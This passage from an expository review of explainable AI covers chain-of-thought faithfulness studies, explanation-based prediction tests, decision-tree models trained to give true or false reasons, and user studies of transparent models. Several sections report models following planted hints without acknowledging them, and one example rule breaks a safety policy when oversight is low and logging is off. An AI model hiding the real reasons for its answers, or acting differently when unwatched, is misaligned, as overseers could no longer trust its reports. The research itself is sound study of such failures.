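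They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The professor's opinion changes which arguments the model writes, and those arguments then change the answer. The reasoning is then part of how the model reached its answer, but a reader still can't tell why the model chose those arguments. An applicant who gets one letter from the bank also gains nothing from a fuller explanation that the model might have written on another attempt.

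*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models with publicly available weights and found that the share of hints they acknowledged, among those that influenced their answers, ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies, so a user who sees only the reply will miss most of them.

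*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines answers that models adapt to a user's preferences, such as political views. All 15 models were less likely to record the decision to adapt the answer when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails than when a summary stated it directly. The models were also less likely to record it when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message.

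Dhoot and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in the data around science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. They then measured how often the model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

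When a model had to solve a small calculation to find the planted answer, the figure fell close to zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points. A model that needs written steps to decode a hint can't easily follow it without leaving written evidence. But the model may also be less likely to follow a hint that takes effort, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

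### Predicting the answer to a related question

A planted hint tests for one kind of omission, but the rest of the explanation may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Their test, published in February, has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
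2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the second question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

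They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, which covered health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five predictors took part, and the results are averages over them. To compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

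For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without the explanation. The explanation added 9.55 percentage points, or 34.7 per cent of the possible 27.5-point improvement. The last column below shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, a case the researchers call highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain | Highly misleading |
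|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that they contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the information comes from the model's own reasoning, since a sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor no matter who wrote it.

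Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, a model's own explanations achieved 30.2 to 35.9 per cent of the possible gain, and the replacements 28.0 to 33.2 per cent. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Some of the replacements may also be accurate, if the models weigh the same factors in similar ways.

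Part of the gain also depends on the predictors' weaknesses. Without an explanation, they all predicted too often that the answer would change, and explanations made this mistake less common. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

The figures for misleading explanations need similar care because they count every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. In some cases, though, the explanation clearly misled the predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

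Explanations helped least with these dilemmas, achieving 6.0 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, they made predictions about the dilemmas worse.

The models gave their answers and explanations in random order, so the main results don't separate reasons written before an answer from reasons written after it. For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanation in the reply with the longer reasoning that came before the reply. The reasoning is more plausibly part of the computation that produced the answer, but the explanation helped the predictors more, even though it averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722.

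An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well even when it comes from outside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI system investigate why Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The system suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. After it renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues note that such explanations are claims about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation.

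### Models that follow a known decision tree

Nobody knows the true rule an ordinary language model follows, so its stated reasons can't be checked against that rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore generated decision trees and trained 720 small language models to follow them. Each tree used between one and four of an input's ten named fields to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car.

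All the models learned to give the tree's answer. One group also learned to give the true reason after it, and another learned to give a false reason based only on fields the tree never tests. The remaining models got no training in giving reasons. One of the paper's examples is a tree for deciding whether to break a safety policy. The true reason is that oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The false reason cites the user's authorisation, the user's trust score and the complexity of the request.

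For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. The researchers repeated the test with the model's stated reasons added:

| Training in giving reasons | Correct predictions from answers alone | Correct predictions from answers and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% |
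| False reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so only the gain from true reasons is clear. That gain was probably limited because each reason covers just one path, and ten inputs can't reach all 16 leaves of a four-level tree. The test also recorded only the first ten tokens of each reason. False reasons may have done little harm to accuracy because GPT-5.1 could compare them with the ten answers. Even so, its guessed rules included irrelevant fields more often than chance would predict.

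The researchers kept only models that matched their tree on more than 95 per cent of test inputs, so even the models that gave false reasons met this threshold. A model can therefore reliably follow one rule while describing another with the same confidence. The training examples determined whether the reasons were true, and nothing in the network's design forced the reasons to match the answers.

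Even the true reasons came after the answer, so they can't have produced it. They are true in the sense that they match the rule the answers follow. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the networks carry out that rule as a tree internally. The networks could reach the same answers differently, just as the bank's two equivalent trees can approve the same people through different steps.

They also tested relevance patching, a post hoc method that uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the answer. With this method, 78.7 per cent of predictions were correct for the models that gave false reasons, better than with reading those reasons. For the models that gave true reasons, 79.4 per cent were correct, slightly worse than with reading them. A bank with an ordinary model wouldn't know whether the model's reasons were true or false.

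The researchers used a model with only two billion parameters and deliberately taught it the false reasons. Their experiment shows that a model can give such reasons, but not how often models do so in ordinary use.

### The four questions for written reasons

Reasoning that comes before the answer is sometimes part of the computation that produces it. We know this because models have given wrong answers that followed from reasoning supplied to them. An explanation that comes after the answer plays no part in producing it, even if the explanation is accurate. Neither accounts for the whole prediction, because the network also processes the question and performs calculations that don't appear in the text.

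Written reasons use ordinary words, so readers don't have to guess what a prototype or a filter stands for. This makes them easy to understand but also easy to trust too much. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the digits when adding 36 and 59 was clear, but it didn't fully describe how the model got the answer.

Such reasons help people predict how a change to the input would affect the answer, but in Mayne and colleagues' tests, between 18 and 30 per cent of predictions made with the explanation were wrong. A refused applicant who is told "the debts are too high" could reasonably guess that paying off some debt would help. The bank could test that guess by lowering the debts in the application and running the model again. If the verdict changes, the reason was useful evidence about the model's behaviour, even if the model wrote it after reaching the verdict.

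## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases on four questions. Grad-CAM has its own row because it matches the class activation map only in networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer.

| Case | Is it part of the computation? | How much of the prediction does it cover? | Do the names or pictures fit? | Which changes can a reader predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
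| Small decision tree | Yes | All of it | Usually, if the data columns mean what they say | Any change to the inputs |
| Class activation map | Yes, regrouped by location | The class score except a constant, but not the feature maps | The enlarged picture may highlight the wrong pixels | Changes to cells, not to pixels |
| Grad-CAM on other networks | Only partly | No fixed share | It may highlight cells that have no effect | None reliably |
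| SENN | Yes | The whole sum, but not how its terms arose | Readers guess from example images | Removing a term, and roughly also small input changes |
| Selected words | Yes, for the predictor | The predictor's step only | The choice of words may be a code | Changes to unselected words after selection |
| Prototypes | Yes | The class score, if the list is complete | Viewers guess what a match means | Changes to similarities and weights |
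| Concept bottleneck | Yes | The step from concepts to class | The values may carry extra information | Corrections to concept values |
| Steerling-8B | Yes | Most of a token's score, partly through unnamed concepts | Moderately well | Changes in the final sum |
| Written reasons | Sometimes, if they come before the answer | Unknown | Clear words, but causes may be missing | Many, with frequent errors |

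### An exact last step on top of an unexplained network

Most of these explanations exactly describe the model's last step, which is usually a weighted sum. They don't explain how the network computed the inputs to that step.

When a model's last step is a weighted sum, the sum is itself an exact explanation of that step. The harder task of recognising a bird or a diseased lung happens earlier, and so do most of the failures. ProtoPNet relied on compression artefacts, L2X encoded a digit in its choice of pixel, and concept networks identified the species before the leg colour, although the last step worked as its designers described in each case.

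The designs differ in how tightly they restrict the hidden stage. BagNet restricts each cell to a small patch of the image, concept bottleneck models tie the hidden stage's outputs to human labels, and SENN only penalizes misleading weights. None of these restrictions shows how the hidden stage works, although a tight one rules out many ways it could work.

A small decision tree on measured facts has no hidden stage, but this depends more on the facts than on the tree. Suppose a tree for identifying birds first tests whether a neural network's value for "red breast" is above 0.5. The path through the tree is still short and exact, but the value may also carry information about the beak, and the other problems of concept bottleneck models return. A tree that tests a credit agency's assessment has the same weakness.

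Written reasons are the only case in the table with no exact step. Telling a model to be open about its reasons doesn't create an exact step and can make its answers worse. In an experiment reported in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), explicitly telling models to be transparent raised the share of hints they acknowledged from 51.4 to 86.4 per cent. But it also raised their susceptibility to the hints from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent and lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent.

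### A statement for every part and every combination

Merry and colleagues propose a test to replace the assumption that trees and regressions are explainable. They treat a model as a graph of small operations connected by the data that flows between them. Anyone who calls the model inherently explainable must divide the graph into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence for each statement. That person must do the same for every way the parts combine, until a single statement covers the whole model from input to output. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing a part to see what changes, provided the intended audience accepts that kind of evidence.

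A regression with five features passes easily. Each feature gets a statement such as "every extra late payment adds 3 points", with the coefficient as evidence, and the combination is simply the sum of the five amounts. With 10,000 features, each statement is just as easy to verify, but the combination is a problem because "all 10,000 amounts add up" only repeats that the model is linear. Haga and Vickers gave NIST a similar example. Developers might make such a model pass by sorting its features into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medication, but those groups may not exist.

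For a decision tree, each path gets a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the prediction is this", and these statements are combined by the rule that exactly one path matches any input. Merry and colleagues conclude that trees meet their criterion. They seem to judge trees more leniently than regressions, since "exactly one of these million paths matches" is no more helpful than "all 10,000 amounts add up". Their criterion also can't detect redundant tests, because a statement with unnecessary conditions is still true.

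Ordinary neural networks are difficult because nobody knows where to divide them. Merry and colleagues consider a tiny network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Its 336 connections can be grouped into 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible sets, any of which might form a meaningful part. Algorithms for optimal trees can skip most of a huge search, but there is little to guide the search when every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A sparse network has natural boundaries, which is part of the appeal of weight-sparse transformers.

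Their full example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. It combines 12 facts about the patient and three interactions between them into a total η, then computes:

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

S, the chance of getting through five years without such an event when η is zero, is 0.9832 for women. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol with no other risk factors therefore has a risk of 1.7 per cent. Smoking multiplies exp(η) by 1.86, which raises her risk to 3.1 per cent.

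Merry and colleagues wrote 12 statements about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the whole model. The statement about blood-pressure drugs shows why a coefficient alone isn't enough. It explains that doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at higher risk. Without that explanation, a reader might think the drugs are dangerous, because at average blood pressure, taking them multiplies exp(η) by 1.40 for women and 1.34 for men.

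Some of the other statements are wrong. In one, former smokers have a 15 to 25 per cent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the figures listed as evidence give 8 to 9 per cent. In another, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40, but the coefficients printed below it give about 2.5 times for women. A generative AI tool drafted the explanation, and Merry and colleagues checked it by hand. Strictly, an explanation with false statements in it fails their criterion. PREDICT itself probably still passes, because anyone can correct the statements from the coefficients, and such mistakes are easy to find with each claim next to its evidence.

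Merry and colleagues don't discuss class activation maps, but by inference nobody has yet shown that a network such as ResNet-50 meets the criterion. The final weighting and averaging are easy to state and verify, but all 2,048 of the last feature maps, and the layers before them, would also need a verified statement of what they respond to. Starting the graph at the last feature maps would leave the same problem as the large regression, with 2,048 unnamed features. SoftCAM has the same unexplained layers, so it hasn't been shown to meet the criterion either.

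The map does group those features meaningfully in one way, by location. This might satisfy a reader who only wants to know which cells the score came from. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, which leaves some room for such a reader.

Merry and colleagues offer the criterion as a sufficient condition for inherent explainability and say explicitly that it isn't a necessary one, so a model that fails it may still be inherently explainable. The criterion can therefore justify applying the label to PREDICT, but not denying it to ResNet-50. Their conclusion that dense networks are not inherently explainable doesn't follow from a sufficient condition alone.

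### The whole model or one stated question

The criterion reflects the strict view that a model explains itself only if people can account for all of it. Pinto and Paquette (2025) try to build such a neural network in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*. They define "explanatory potential" as the share of a model's predictions that a set of evidence can account for, and aim for 100 per cent.

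One network detects students who game a tutoring program, for example by guessing until an answer works. It learns only patterns of up to three consecutive actions, and training pushes every weight in a pattern towards 0 or 1. The network reports gaming when a student's actions match a pattern exactly, so no hidden stage remains. The patterns may still be a lot to read, since training starts with 2,048 possible patterns, whereas an earlier model based on a human expert's knowledge had 13.

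The best argument for the strict view is that hidden stages caused most of the failures in the earlier cases. A looser standard could also exclude almost no models. Nearly every neural classifier ends in a weighted sum, so nearly every one would count as self-explaining if the explanation only had to show how the last layer computed that sum.

On the weaker view, a model can be self-explaining for one stated question while most of it stays opaque. Madsen and colleagues' five conditions for Steerling-8B fit this view. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) is close to it, because it judges explanations by how much they help with a specified decision. It reanalyses a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help, and finds that all three types of explanation improved their decisions. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), Zhou and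 Danks make the related argument that interpretability isn't an intrinsic property of a model, because engineers, users and the people affected by a decision need different things from it.

One argument for the weaker view is that hardly anyone needs an explanation of the whole model. A refused applicant wants to know what to change or dispute. A radiologist who corrects the value for "bone spur" wants to know what the correction will do, and can work that out exactly with a concept bottleneck model, even though nobody can read the model's first part. Even the strict view leaves some things unexplained, since the path through a decision tree doesn't show where its thresholds came from.

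The two views disagree about most of the table. On the strict view, small trees and PREDICT have built-in explanations, and the image and language models don't. The weaker view adds several cases, each for its own question:

- The raw class activation map shows how much each cell added to the class score.
- Concept values show how the prediction would respond to a correction.
- Steerling-8B's contributions show how much each concept added to a token's score.

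Both views exclude reasons written after an answer and the attribute scores in Elton's lung networks, because the model uses neither to compute its result. Grad-CAM also fails this test on a network with several final layers, because the network doesn't use Grad-CAM's averaged weights to make its prediction.

The weaker view works only if the right person chooses the question. Developers will naturally prefer one that can be answered well using their model. "Which cells raised the score for pneumonia?" has an exact answer, but a doctor probably wants to know where in the lung the network detected signs of disease, which the map can't show. If the question has to come from the person who relies on the answer, some of the cases the weaker view added no longer qualify.

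### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Tests of faithfulness can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine why this happens for explanations that score or select input features. Two of the tests they discuss are:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the selected features)

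comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the selected features)

Here s is the model's score for the prediction it made. A low result is good on the first test and a high result is good on the second.

The bank's two-test tree approves an applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 5,000, and the explanation is "income". Approval scores 1, refusal scores 0, and a missing value counts as a failed test. With income alone, the applicant still gets the loan, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result. Without income, the applicant still gets the loan because the debts are small, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which here is the worst possible result. Both results are right, because income was enough for approval but wasn't necessary for it.

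Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form to find where they differ. The tests differ in which altered inputs they use for comparison, which responses they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is correct for every use. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features doesn't specify what it claims, so somebody has to decide that based on what the explanation is for.

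Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among factors such as credit history. A factor's share is its average effect on the score over every order in which the factors could change from the reference values to the applicant's. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

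Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
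| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, even though improving either of the other two factors would lower the score more. If the recorded figure for credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking the factors by the last column isn't always better. A model might add a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so this ranking would give neither any weight.

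The purpose of the notice settles some of these choices. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat factors that act together, finding considerations on both sides.

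All eight tests change the input and see how the score changes, which isn't enough to check some built-in explanations. Such tests can't show whether the bank's tree checks income or debts first, because the decisions are the same either way. Finding the order requires looking inside the model, which is easy with a small tree.

### What people do with a transparent model

An explanation can be exact and still fail to improve anyone's decisions. The best-known evidence is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices using a regression with either two features or eight, and only some could see its weights. The two versions' predictions matched for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the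 researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On typical apartments, every group would have done better, on average, by following the model than by adjusting its prices.

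The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate of the apartment's price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

In one of the other two experiments, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, but it essentially disappeared for those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. A better display can apparently prevent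 this harm, but visible weights didn't help people catch the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments.

The researchers could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to choose the unusual apartments. Transparency may therefore be more useful for auditing a whole model than for judging one case at a time. The experiments covered only regressions and members of the public, so they don't show how a doctor would use a small decision tree.

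Newer studies have also found little benefit for individual decisions. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Half saw curves showing exactly how each feature affected the model's prediction. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had not. The average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles made a much clearer difference, raising use of the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent.

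Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They deliberately trained a transparent model on too little data. After practising with its curves and getting feedback on their own predictions, 42 participants had an average error of 99 bicycles, compared with the model's 121. The participants also identified where the model went wrong in about 33 per cent of questions, twice the rate expected from guessing. But every participant saw the curves, so there was no comparison group, and the improvement could have come from the feedback or from knowing that people cycle less in strong wind.

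People may get more from an explanation if they can experiment with it. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants corrected a concept bottleneck model's values less often as the study went on. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people were learning how the model behaved. But participants had to do this probing themselves, and they reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

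A more accurate explanation doesn't guarantee better understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data and a known decision rule, in which the researchers could control how correct each explanation was. Making the explanations moderately less correct reduced people's ability to predict the model's output, but reducing correctness further changed little. Even fully correct explanations didn't ensure good predictions.

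People can also predict how a model will behave when nobody can read its workings. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Accuracy averaged 85 per cent for algorithms that applied a single familiar idea much as people would, such as one that used a language model to rate writing quality. It averaged 54 per cent for the others, close to guessing, although some of these only counted commas or first-person pronouns.

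Participants had to work out the ranking rule from examples. If someone had told them that the algorithm counted first-person pronouns, they could presumably have predicted its rankings easily, which is the advantage of a readable model. They could predict the language model's rankings because its judgements resembled their own, so they might predict wrongly for a post they would judge differently from the model.
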